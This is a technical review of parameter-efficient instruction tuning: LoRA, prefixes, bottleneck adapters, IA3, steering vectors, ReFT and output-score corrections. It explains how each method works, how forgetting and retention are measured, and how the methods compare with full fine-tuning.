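# Instruction tuning with a frozen base model and small trained modules: effects on controllability and retained capabilities

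## What does it mean to freeze a model and train a small module?

Instruction tuning trains a language model that merely continues text to do what a user asks. The most direct method lets every number in the model change. Another method freezes the model, leaving its numbers unchanged, and trains a small added module that alters the computation while the model runs. This module is often less than one per cent of the model's size. Developers adopted this method mainly to save memory, but its advocates claim other benefits. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026), for instance, lists better resistance to forgetting.

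A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, store what it has learned. Leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The weights form matrices, which are grouped into layers. *ReFT* (2024) describes the standard design, in which the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and each layer computes a new set of vectors from the previous layer's. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It computes new hidden states for each prompt using the same weights.

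Pretraining sets a model's weights. Over trillions of tokens of text, the training program compares the model's predictions with the actual next token and adjusts each weight to make that token more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it was trained to continue text rather than to answer questions. When Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave base models multiple-choice questions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, they had to add stopping rules because the models sometimes continued into the next question. Instruction tuning continues the training on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that a plain request works where a base model would need a carefully built prompt.

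Full fine-tuning can change every weight during this second stage, so the update contains as many numbers as the model itself. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that meant 175 billion new numbers for each task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing the pretrained weights and training only a low-rank adaptation, which is the product of two thin matrices added to a frozen one. On GPT-3, the trained part could be as small as 0.01% of the model. The frozen weights still contribute to every prediction, and the training program still traces errors back through them to work out how the module should change, but it never updates them.

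Training fewer weights saves a lot of memory, because training normally keeps several extra numbers in memory for each weight it updates. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred customised versions fitted into 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Many customers can also share one copy of the base model. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) served up to 1,024 customers' modules from a single graphics processor. Thinking Machines argue more generally that small modules should be enough, because instruction data is tiny next to pretraining data and it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a model learned from a gigabit or a megabit of examples.

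The term "small module" covers quite different things. LoRA adds to the weights. Representation finetuning (ReFT) methods leave the weights unchanged and edit hidden states at chosen layers and token positions. A steering vector is simpler, a fixed direction added to hidden states to shift behaviour. Other modules place learned vectors in front of the input or correct the final predictions.

The evidence covers some methods much better than others. In a sample of 20,834 descriptions of published models that mention exactly one method for training a small module, Hugging Face found LoRA in 20,509. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Results about LoRA do not automatically apply to hidden-state edits, because a LoRA acts on every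 token that passes through the matrix it modifies, while the ReFT experiments edited a fixed number of positions at the start and end of the prompt.

### Preserved weights and preserved behaviour

Freezing the base model guarantees that removing the module restores the original model exactly, as long as the module is kept separate from the base weights. Developers often merge a LoRA into the weights for speed, and subtracting it again may leave small rounding errors. Freezing does not guarantee that the model still does everything it did before while the module is attached, because the base and module together compute a new function.

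A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose its weight is 2 after pretraining, so it doubles its input. The new task requires an output of 5 for an input of 1, while the old task still requires an output of 6 for an input of 3.

| Model | Input 1 (new task, wants 5) | Input 3 (old task, wants 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Base: weight 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Full fine-tuning: weight becomes 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Frozen weight 2, plus a trained weight 3 | 5 | 15 |
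| Frozen weight 2, with a trained 3 added to the result | 5 | 9 |
| Either module, detached | 2 | 6 |

The fully tuned model and the frozen model with a trained weight give the same answer to every possible input, including the same wrong answers. The only difference is that the frozen model's original weight, 2, is still on the disk. A developer who fully fine-tunes and keeps a copy of the original file can also restore the original model, but this uses more storage. Adding a constant to the result, a crude stand-in for an edit to hidden states, causes a smaller error at input 3 than adding to the weight does. This is due to the form of the edit, not to freezing. But at input 0.1, where the base gives 0.2, the added constant gives 3.2, an error of 3, while the added weight gives 0.5, an error of only 0.3.

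*SPACE-LoRA* (2026) writes the shift that a new LoRA causes in a layer's output as the LoRA's own matrices applied to that layer's input. Freezing the other weights does not make this shift smaller. Later layers receive the altered output as input, so their outputs change too. Hu and colleagues start one of LoRA's two matrices at zero, so the combined model is identical to the base before training. Training then changes the combined model's behavior, and what matters is how far those changes extend beyond the task.

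Freezing a base model is not enough to preserve its capabilities. Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, argues that with a frozen base "there is nothing to forget", but the paper's own comparison contradicts this. Kishore trained two modules on the same frozen model to fix its errors on a 60-question exam. A LoRA reached 83.3% on the exam but lost 17 points on BoolQ, a reading test, and 30.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A module that corrected only the final predictions reached 53.3% and lost nothing on those tests. A variant that edited hidden states scored 13% on MMLU after a second round of training, below the 25% expected from guessing, though this was a single run on 30 questions and its logs no longer exist.

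Some work doesn't test what a model forgets with the module attached, although that is the model people use. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) shows that full fine-tuning on mathematics lowers a model's scores on three general benchmarks. It leaves LoRA and its own learned prefixes out of the comparison because removing either "exactly recovers the base model". That is true, but a saved copy of the original weights also recovers the base model after full fine-tuning, so it isn't a reason to test only full fine-tuning.

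In some settings, being able to detach the modules is enough to preserve what the model could already do. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) added a new kind of scan to an image classifier. Accuracy on kidney scans stayed at 99.05% with modules but fell to 26.67% under full fine-tuning. The paper warns against presenting this as an algorithmic achievement, since the old scans never pass through the new modules. Instruction tuning doesn't allow this separation. Explaining a point of contract law, for example, requires both the new habit of answering and the old knowledge of the law, so the combined model has to supply both.

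*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026) defines the "adapter tax" ("adapter" is a common word for a module) as the unmodified model's score minus its score with the module attached and the module's memory empty. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish reversibility, meaning that an adaptation can be removed cleanly, from specificity, meaning that it leaves unrelated abilities unchanged. They remark that reversibility is often trivial to assess; assessing specificity requires an experiment.

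### Learning, retention and control

There are three separate questions about a trained module: how much it has learned, how much of the model's earlier ability remains with it attached, and how well people can control the result. A module that has learned nothing and has no effect on the model would leave all of the earlier ability intact. Kishore's LoRA learned more than the rival module but preserved less of that ability.

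Because the module is separate from the base model, a developer can control its effect by multiplying it by a number, usually written α and here called the steering strength. In the one-weight model, α = 0 restores the base and α = 0.5 makes the total weight 3.5. This scaling is always possible, but only tests can show whether a language model at half strength follows instructions half as firmly, writes nonsense, or stops refusing dangerous requests.

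### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting here means that, after training, a model is worse at things the base model could do and the training did not target. Retention is the opposite. Both terms describe the model's behaviour, not how far its weights moved. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data.

Researchers usually measure retained capabilities by scoring the model before and after training on benchmarks outside the training target. The result depends on which benchmarks they choose. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) trained Llama 2 on mathematics and tested it on five sets of common-sense questions, excluding two others on which the model had improved. The exclusion keeps gains from masking losses, but the average over the remaining five can't be used to estimate the overall effect.

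Averages can hide losses even within one benchmark. Harmon and colleagues point out that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they compare answers question by question. They count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before training and wrong afterward, and as gained if the reverse happened. For example, if a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, it could have forgotten 15% of the questions and gained 5%.

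Some of those flips happen by chance. A model guessing among four options gets three wrong for every one it gets right, so if 20% of its answers are wrong before training, about 6.7% are correct guesses. If 30% are wrong after training, about 2% of all questions should change from right to wrong by chance, which leaves 13% as the corrected estimate of forgetting. This correction assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after training are independent.

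Even after correction, measured forgetting doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe a model specialised for programming that might answer a question about a president and then add code, which makes it hard for the scoring program to extract the answer. Conversely, instruction tuning can raise a score merely by making old knowledge easier to draw out with a plain question.

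The other common measure is loss on general text, which is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, compared released models with their bases on a million tokens of web text. Loss rose by 0.354 nats per token in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 7B, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 30%. Loss rose by only 0.050 in Qwen2.5 7B. The measure needs no answer key, detects small changes, and works just as well with a module attached. For example, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports 0.12 nats of forgetting for a LoRA trained on Korean text.

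A rise in loss is harder to interpret than a wrong answer, because training a model to write helpful replies can make it worse at predicting web pages even if it keeps its knowledge. Yang undid 36% of the rise in OLMo-2 7B with a fixed adjustment to the final predictions. But a similar adjustment also undid 29% of random damage in a simulation, so this recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge survived.

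Either measure can mislead when one method has trained for longer. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) therefore compares forgetting only between models that have reached the same loss on the new data. This precaution is especially important for small modules. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* confirms that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but a module that had learned less would also show less forgetting.

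## How do the different kinds of module work?

Modules differ mainly in where they change the model's computation. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts. The attention part lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. It multiplies each token's hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The model scores how well the current token's query matches each key, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to the hidden state, so it works as a running total, called the residual stream.

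The table gives the typical size of one unit of each module, for a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, as in the Llama models with 7 billion weights. Most modules repeat this unit across many layers or matrices, so the complete module is usually larger.

| Module | What training adjusts | Numbers trained | Can it merge into the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 10 vectors in front of the prompt | 40,960 | No |
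| Prefix | 10 extra keys and values in one layer | 81,920 | No |
| Bottleneck adapter | A small network of width 8 after one part of a layer | 69,640 | No |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices of rank 8 beside one weight matrix | 65,536 | Yes |
| IA3 | Three scaling vectors in one layer | 24,576 | Yes |
| Steering vector | One vector at one layer | 4,096 | Only if it acts on every token |
| LoReFT | One edit of rank 8 at one layer | 65,544 | No |
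| Fixed output correction | One number for each of 32,000 possible tokens | 32,000 | Yes |

### Soft prompts and prefixes

A token's embedding is the vector that represents it before the first layer. A written instruction can only supply the embeddings of real tokens. Prompt tuning removes this limit by placing trained vectors in front of the prompt while keeping the model frozen, as Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) did in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation* (2023) writes the new input as two stacked matrices, [X_p; X_e]. X_e has one row for each token of the prompt, X_p has the added vectors as its rows, and training changes only X_p.

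Prefix-tuning extends this to every layer. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) observe that context can steer a model without changing its weights. For example, the word "Barack" makes the model much more likely to produce "Obama" next. They wanted to find the context that best steers a model towards a whole task, even if no real words correspond to it. In every layer, the keys and values at the prefix positions come directly from a trained table, while the model computes all other positions as usual. Training the table directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller table through an extra network, which they discarded after training.

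A prefix can reduce the attention that the real tokens receive at a layer, but it can't change their relative shares there. If the prefix takes a share λ of the attention, the layer's attention output becomes (1 − λ) times the old output plus λ times an average of the prefix's values. For example, if two tokens had 60% and 40% of the attention and the prefix takes a fifth, they now have 48% and 32%, so the ratio is still 3 to 2. The ratio can change only in later layers, because the prefix has already altered the hidden states that those layers receive.

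Hu and colleagues point out that a prefix also uses up positions available for the user's text, so enlarging it eventually leaves the model unable to take long inputs. They found prefixes hard to train too, with performance sometimes falling as the prefix grew. The evidence on soft prompts is mixed. Lester and colleagues matched full fine-tuning once their models exceeded billions of weights, but Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, couldn't reach reasonable accuracy with soft prompts on a model of 3 billion weights and saw scores fluctuate wildly during training. This looks like a training problem, since a soft prompt can represent any written prompt of the same length and many others.

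### Bottleneck adapters

An adapter in the original sense is a small network inserted into each layer. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, placed one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part, just before each part's result joins the running total. If x is that result, the adapter replaces it with

x + U f(Dx + c) + e

The matrix D shrinks x from d numbers to a much smaller number m, f is a nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to d numbers. The vectors c and e are constant offsets. The narrow middle, called the bottleneck, keeps the number of parameters in the adapter down to 2md + d + m. Houlsby and colleagues' adapters had between 0.5% and 8% as many parameters as the original model. They started the matrices near zero so that the adapter initially passed x through almost unchanged, and found that training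 could fail if the adapter changed x too much at the start.

The nonlinear function lets an adapter act like a switch, responding strongly to some inputs and not at all to others, which a purely linear change can't do. But apart from the constant offset e, all its changes still lie in at most m directions.

That same nonlinear function prevents merging, because no single matrix can replace two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. The model therefore has to run the adapter as an extra step every time. This adds little arithmetic, but each step can start only after the previous one finishes, and the delay matters when a graphics processor has little other work to do. Hu and colleagues measured the slowdown on GPT-2 medium, using two adapter designs with 11 million parameters. The adapters slowed the model by 5.0% and 8.4% when it processed 16 inputs of 256 tokens at once, but by 20.7%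 and 30.3% when it processed a single input of 128 tokens.

### LoRA

LoRA leaves the layers as they are and changes the weight matrices inside them. For a frozen matrix W, the matrix in use becomes

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If the frozen matrix W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying the input by A gives one number, which measures how far the input points in A's direction. B is multiplied by that number and added to the output. If the input has no component in A's direction, the output is exactly that of the frozen matrix. At rank 8, there are eight such pairs of rows and columns.

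*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters LoRA trains for a matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, its LoRA has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 parameters, or one for every 256 weights in the matrix. The same formula explains the 0.01% figure for GPT-3, which has 96 layers of width 12,288. Applying LoRA to two matrices per layer at rank 4 trains 96 × 2 × 4 × 24,576 parameters, or about 18.9 million out of 175 billion.

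Hu and colleagues start B at zero and A at random values. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for each matrix includes the other matrix as a factor. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

The α in this formula is a constant that the developer fixes before training. The literature also uses α for the steering strength, which is a separate quantity. With r = 8 and α = 16, the formula doubles BA both during and after training, and the doubled BA is the module at full strength. A user who wants half the effect applies a steering strength of 0.5 to the trained module, which gives W + 0.5 × (α/r)BA. Dividing by r is meant to keep the size of the change similar when the developer tries different ranks. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and left it there, because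 changing α has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. Later experiments cited by He and colleagues support α = 2r, since a constant α can leave a high-rank LoRA using only a few of its available directions.

At full rank, a LoRA can produce any change to its matrix that full fine-tuning can, but for a square matrix this takes twice as many numbers as the matrix itself contains. At rank 8, it can change the output in only 8 of 4,096 directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs few directions, and on their GPT-3 tasks a rank of one or two was enough. LoRA's change is also linear, so doubling the input to the matrix doubles the change, and no input is too small to have an effect. Nonlinear steps elsewhere in the model can still turn this into more complicated behaviour. Variants such as DoRA and PiSSA modify the method, but He and colleagues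 found in more than 3,000 experiments that plain LoRA with well-chosen settings matches or beats most of the 20 variants they tested.

### Merging a LoRA into the weights

Because BA has the same shape as W, a developer can compute W + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W. The merged model then does exactly as much arithmetic as the base model. Without merging, the model has to multiply by A and B separately. For the matrix above, this adds only 0.4% to the number of multiplications, but it can slow the model by more than that because graphics processors run small separate operations inefficiently. He and colleagues note that an unmerged LoRA adds computation during training as well as in use.

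Merging loses some of the advantages of a separate module. A merged copy is as large as the base model, so it no longer saves storage, and changing the steering strength means recomputing the weights. Merging also makes it hard to serve different customers together. Providers save time by processing requests in batches, and a merged matrix applies one customer's changes to every request in the batch. Hu and colleagues point out that a provider can leave LoRAs unmerged and pick the right one for each request, though this adds some delay. Li and Liang's claim that prefixes allow mixed batches and other lightweight methods don't is therefore too strong.

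### Rescaling with IA3

IA3, which Liu and colleagues introduced partly to make mixed batches easy, trains no matrices at all. It multiplies numbers that the model already computes. Each layer gets three trained vectors: one rescales the keys, one the values, and one the intermediate results of the feed-forward part. With ⊙ for multiplication number by number, attention becomes

softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ Kᵀ)/√d_k)(l_v ⊙ V)

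and the feed-forward part becomes (l_ff ⊙ γ(W₁x))W₂. Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, γ is the nonlinear function, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. All three vectors start as ones, so the model is unchanged at first. Rescaling the keys changes which tokens match a query, so IA3 can redistribute attention among the real tokens within a layer, as a prefix can't.

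Rescaling can amplify a number, shrink it, remove it or flip its sign, but it can't build a new combination of numbers. If the model computes (2, 1, 0), scaling by (2, 1, 5) gives (4, 1, 0), and the last number will stay zero whatever the scaling. Rank is also an incomplete measure of what a module can express. Rescaling all 4,096 outputs of a matrix can change it in 4,096 independent directions, far more than a LoRA of rank 8 can, but the LoRA has sixteen times as many trained numbers and can create combinations that rescaling can't.

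When a model serves a single task, IA3 adds no computation at inference, because its learned vectors can be merged into the model's weights. Scaling the output of a matrix is the same as scaling its rows beforehand, since l ⊙ Wx = (l ⊙ W)x. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that the feed-forward vector still adds a small overhead, but that vector can be merged too. It scales the inputs of W₂, so the developer can scale the corresponding weights of W₂ instead.

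How well rescaling works seems to depend on how much new material the model has to learn. Liu and colleagues trained a model of 3 billion weights on 20 to 70 examples per task, and IA3 was the only one of ten small-module methods to beat full fine-tuning. The model had already been trained on many tasks, and the new ones were all classification or multiple choice. In *RoSA* (2024), IA3 did worse than LoRA on three larger datasets, covering school mathematics, generating text from data and writing database queries. The paper's explanation is that IA3 has too few parameters to fit such complex tasks. This is plausible, but the restriction to rescaling could also be responsible, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

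### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes the hidden state directly:

h + αv

Here α is the steering strength, and v is a fixed direction that developers can find without training. Ostermann and colleagues describe methods that run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. The subtraction is meant to cancel most of what the two prompts have in common, so that the difference points from one concept to the other.

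A developer can also train v by gradient descent with the base frozen, but the strength α is then awkward to choose. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the usual method tries many values after training and samples hundreds of responses for each vector. The researchers instead train α and v together. They conclude that the learning rate for α should be proportional to √n, and the rate for v to 1/√n, to keep the product αv at a sensible size in models of any width n. Going from a width of 1,024 to 4,096 would therefore double the rate for α and halve the rate for v.

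A fixed vector produces the same shift whatever the hidden state was. It can't express "only when the user asks about medicine", although later layers may react differently to the same shift in different contexts. An input-dependent version adds a condition:

h + α·ReLU(wᵀh + b)v

The product wᵀh measures how far h points in a trained direction w, b sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Take h = (2, 1, 0), w = (0, 1, 0), b = −0.5, v = (1, 0, 0) and α = 2. Then wᵀh is 1 and adding b leaves 0.5, so the edit adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the first number of h and gives (3, 1, 0). If the second number of h were 0, the value inside ReLU would be −0.5 and h would not change. The module has the structure of a bottleneck adapter of width one with a strength control, applied to the residual stream. It needs 8,193 numbers when the residual stream has width 4,096, about twice as many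 as the fixed vector.

Either form takes very little computation. The choice of which tokens to edit matters more. Steering vectors traditionally act on the prompt and on every token the model generates. Bao and colleagues say this can degrade the writing at any steering strength. They instead edit only a few tokens of the prompt, a design they took from ReFT.

### ReFT and the origin of LoReFT

ReFT grew out of experiments meant to explain models rather than train them. In these experiments, called interchange interventions, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy a hidden state from one run into the other to find out what that state represents. For example, they might copy the hidden state for "Rome" into a run on "Paris is a city in". If the model then answers "Italy" instead of "France", the copied state carries the information the model uses to name the country.

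A concept may occupy only some directions of a hidden state, so copying all of it can bring along unrelated information. A distributed interchange intervention copies only the part in chosen directions. *ReFT* writes it as

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where b is the hidden state in the run that the experiment edits, s is the hidden state from the other run, and the rows of R are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Rb gives the present values in those directions, Rs gives the values to copy, and Rᵀ converts the difference back into a full-sized vector. Distributed alignment search trains R to find the directions in which copying best produces the predicted change of answer.

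LoReFT uses the same operation but needs no second run. It replaces the copied values Rs with values that a trained formula, Wh + b, computes from the hidden state itself:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

In this formula, W is a small trained matrix, not one of the model's weight matrices, and b is a trained constant. Training adjusts R, W and b so that the model gives the desired responses. The edit sets the values in R's directions to Wh + b and leaves the parts of h at right angles to those directions unchanged.

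As a rank-1 example, let h = (2, 1, 0), R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 3. The current value along R is Rh = 2, and the target is Wh + b = 1 + 3 = 4. Rᵀ turns the difference of 2 into (2, 0, 0), and adding this to h gives (4, 1, 0). A steering strength of 0.5 would move h half as far, to (3, 1, 0).

*ReFT* also defines a simpler version called DiReFT, h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), which doesn't subtract the present value and doesn't require directions at right angles. With the same directions, W₂ = R and W₁ = W, it computes the same 4 but adds it to the 2 already there, which gives (6, 1, 0). The difference between setting a value and adding to it becomes clearer when the starting value varies:

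| Edit | Starting from (2, 1, 0) | Starting from (10, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, αv = (2, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | (12, 1, 0) |
| Rescaling, first number doubled | (4, 1, 0) | (20, 1, 0) |
| LoReFT | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| DiReFT with the same directions | (6, 1, 0) | (14, 1, 0) |

DiReFT can make the same edit. With W₁ = (−1, 1, 0), it also gives (4, 1, 0) from both starting points, because the −1 does the subtraction. At equal rank, each formula can produce every edit that the other can, but they differ in how easily training finds a good one. The ablations in *ReFT* fit this. On arithmetic problems with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, LoReFT averaged 42.6%, compared with 42.9% without the subtraction and 42.4% without the right angles. DiReFT, with its own settings, averaged 40.6%. Making LoReFT's target a constant lowered its average to 37.1%, and adding a constant vector instead,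 as a steering vector does, lowered it to 31.3%. So it helps to let the edit depend on the input, although the two constant versions also had only half as many trained numbers.

DiReFT resembles LoRA applied to hidden states. In both, one thin matrix reduces a vector to r numbers and another expands those numbers into a change. LoRA adds the change to the output of a frozen weight matrix, while DiReFT adds it, along with a constant, to the hidden state. LoRA can't act there directly because the residual stream is a running total with no weight matrix. The closest it can come is modifying the last matrix of the attention part, whose output is added directly to that total.

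### Choosing layers and positions for ReFT

A ReFT developer has to choose the rank and which tokens and layers to edit. *ReFT* edits the hidden states of prompt tokens only, not those of generated tokens. The edits still affect the answer because later layers compute keys and values from the edited hidden states, and the model uses these when it attends to the prompt.

The best choice of tokens, layers and rank depends on the task. For instruction following on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the best results came from editing the first five and last five tokens of the prompt, with a rank of 4, in only four of the model's 32 layers (3, 9, 18 and 24). For arithmetic, editing all the layers worked best. Editing a single token was always worse than editing several, but editing too many could slow training. The paper recommends starting with every layer and then removing some, and starting with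 a low rank, since a higher one often brings no gain. It also recommends using the same trained edit for the tokens at the start and end of the prompt, which halves the number of parameters.

One LoReFT edit has 2rd + r trained parameters, where r is the rank and d is the model's width. At rank 8 and width 4,096 that is 65,544, only 8 more than a LoRA of the same rank for one square matrix. LoReFT modules are much smaller than typical LoRAs because they act in few places, often at low rank.

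Small edits can nevertheless have a large effect on a model's output. In one experiment, a rank-1 edit with a constant target and 4,097 parameters was applied to the last token of a short prompt at a single layer. It made the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA recite up to 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but only up to 128 tokens of a random sequence. The model had very probably seen the book in pretraining, so the edit was mostly retrieving text already stored in the frozen weights.

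An edit made only to the prompt may lose influence as the answer grows longer. *ReFT* suggests this as one reason LoReFT did less well on problems that need written-out reasoning. A developer also cannot merge such an edit into the model's weights, because a weight matrix applies in the same way to every token and the edit applies only to some. However, the edits add little time in use, since the model computes them once, while processing the prompt. Edits of rank 8 at ten layers, on the last token of the prompt, added about 0.05 seconds to the generation of 256 tokens.

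### Corrections to the output scores

The last place to intervene is after the final layer. The model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then raises e to each score and divides each result by their total to get the probabilities. Adding 2 to one token's score therefore multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 45%.

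A fixed correction to the next-token scores favours the same tokens in every context, as Yang's adjustment to instruction-tuned models did, whereas a correction that a small network computes from the final hidden state can vary with the context. If large enough, either can force any next token, but neither can change the hidden states that produced the scores. If those states misrepresent the question, a correction can only change which next token is selected, and it affects later steps only through the selected tokens. This may be why Kishore's module of this type left other abilities intact but fixed fewer errors than the LoRA did.

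A fixed correction requires one addition per possible token at each step, while the computation needed for a computed correction depends on the size of the network that produces it. Weighted decoding, an older technique, also adjusts the choice of the next token. Li and Liang see no straightforward way to use it for fine-grained control of content, such as making a description match the entries of a table, because it steers broad attributes of a sentence, like its topic or whether it sounds positive.

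## Can a small module teach instruction following as well as full training does?

On most instruction datasets, a LoRA can learn about as much as full fine-tuning if it has enough parameters for the data and a learning rate chosen for it. There is much less evidence for methods that edit hidden states, though some of their scores are higher. Researchers measure success either by loss on held-out examples or by the quality of the trained model's answers, and the two measures sometimes lead to different conclusions.

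### The ReFT test of 2024

An early result comes from *ReFT*, which trained Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with responses selected for quality. It scored the model's answers with AlpacaEval v1.0, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins.

| Training method | Share of parameters trained | Win rate |
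|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.93 |
| LoRA | 0.1245% | 81.48 |
| DiReFT | 0.0039% | 84.85 |
| LoReFT | 0.0039% | 85.60 |
| LoReFT, half the rank | 0.0019% | 84.12 |
| LoReFT, 1,000 examples only | 0.0039% | 81.91 |

LoReFT beat full fine-tuning by almost five points, and by one point when trained on one sixty-fourth of the data. This suggests that scores on the test depend mostly on the style of the answers, which a model that already has the knowledge can learn from a few examples.

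The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The ReFT team trained only the ReFT models and took the scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA from *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (2024). They chose LoReFT's settings using the same benchmark, AlpacaEval, though with a different model, training set and judge, so LoReFT may have benefited from more relevant tuning. Each ReFT score is an average of only two runs, and a single AI judge made all the comparisons. The team also did not measure what the models had forgotten.

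The LoRA baseline may also have been weak. It trained 0.1245% of the model's parameters, or about 8.4 million, which matches a rank-16 LoRA that modifies two attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers (32 × 2 × 16 × 8,192). Later experiments found that LoRA learns much better when it also modifies the feed-forward layers.

### Where hidden-state edits did worse

LoReFT scored lower than LoRA on arithmetic. With LLaMA-7B it averaged 42.6% on four sets of word problems, against 46.9% for LoRA, and with the 13B model it averaged 49.6% against 51.1%. Most of the 7B gap came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where LoReFT scored 26.0% and LoRA 37.5%. On common-sense questions, which the model answers without written reasoning, LoReFT scored higher, at 80.2% against 74.7%. LoReFT may have done worse on arithmetic partly because the influence of its edits fades over long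 answers, and *ReFT* also points to the greater difficulty of arithmetic.

In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that modules trained on GSM8K did worse at arithmetic when they acted only on the prompt instead of on every token. With Llama 3.1 8B, this restriction lowered LoRA's score from 60.8% to 56.1%. The drop was larger for DiReFT, which edits hidden states and fell from 57.2% to 47.7%.

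But length alone can't be the reason. The same team trained models to write texts of a requested length, up to about 20,000 tokens. A LoRA acting only on the prompt followed the requests as well as an ordinary LoRA did, however long the text. DiReFT restricted to the prompt failed, even though its influence persisted. The model wrote at great length whatever the request, and on most of the longer requests it reached the 32,000-token limit. Raising the rank from 16 to 128 didn't help. The researchers suspect that the edit gives the model a fixed push towards long answers without conveying the requested length, but they haven't established the mechanism.

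Lanpouthakoun and colleagues also found a fault in the original ReFT design. Unlike a new LoRA, a new ReFT edit immediately changed the hidden states at random, so early training had to undo that change. Raising LoReFT's rank also didn't reliably improve it. Starting the edits at zero and scaling them by 1/√r, where r is the rank, fixed both problems. The arithmetic scores from 2024 may therefore understate what hidden-state edits can learn.

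With the repaired design, they trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on Tülu 3, a broad instruction dataset. They averaged its scores on GSM8K, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise constraints such as a word limit. Every module acted on all tokens. DiReFT at rank 16 averaged 52.7, while a LoRA of roughly similar size, at rank 1, averaged 49.6. The next larger pair averaged 52.3 and 48.9, respectively. On the 1B model, LoRA scored slightly higher in both pairs. These results show that a hidden-state edit can compete with LoRA at teaching instruction following. They don't show that it can match full training, because the experiment had no full fine-tuning run.

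### The learning rate problem

A comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is unfair if either uses a poor learning rate. The model learns too slowly if the rate is too low, while too high a rate makes each step overshoot and can cause training to collapse. For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines therefore tried a range of learning rates in every condition and compared the best results. The experiments covered Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, with Tulu3 as the data for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for long written reasoning. The models went through the data once.

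At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curve, with loss falling steadily against the logarithm of the number of steps. On the 1B model, LoRA ended slightly better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. To achieve this, LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8.

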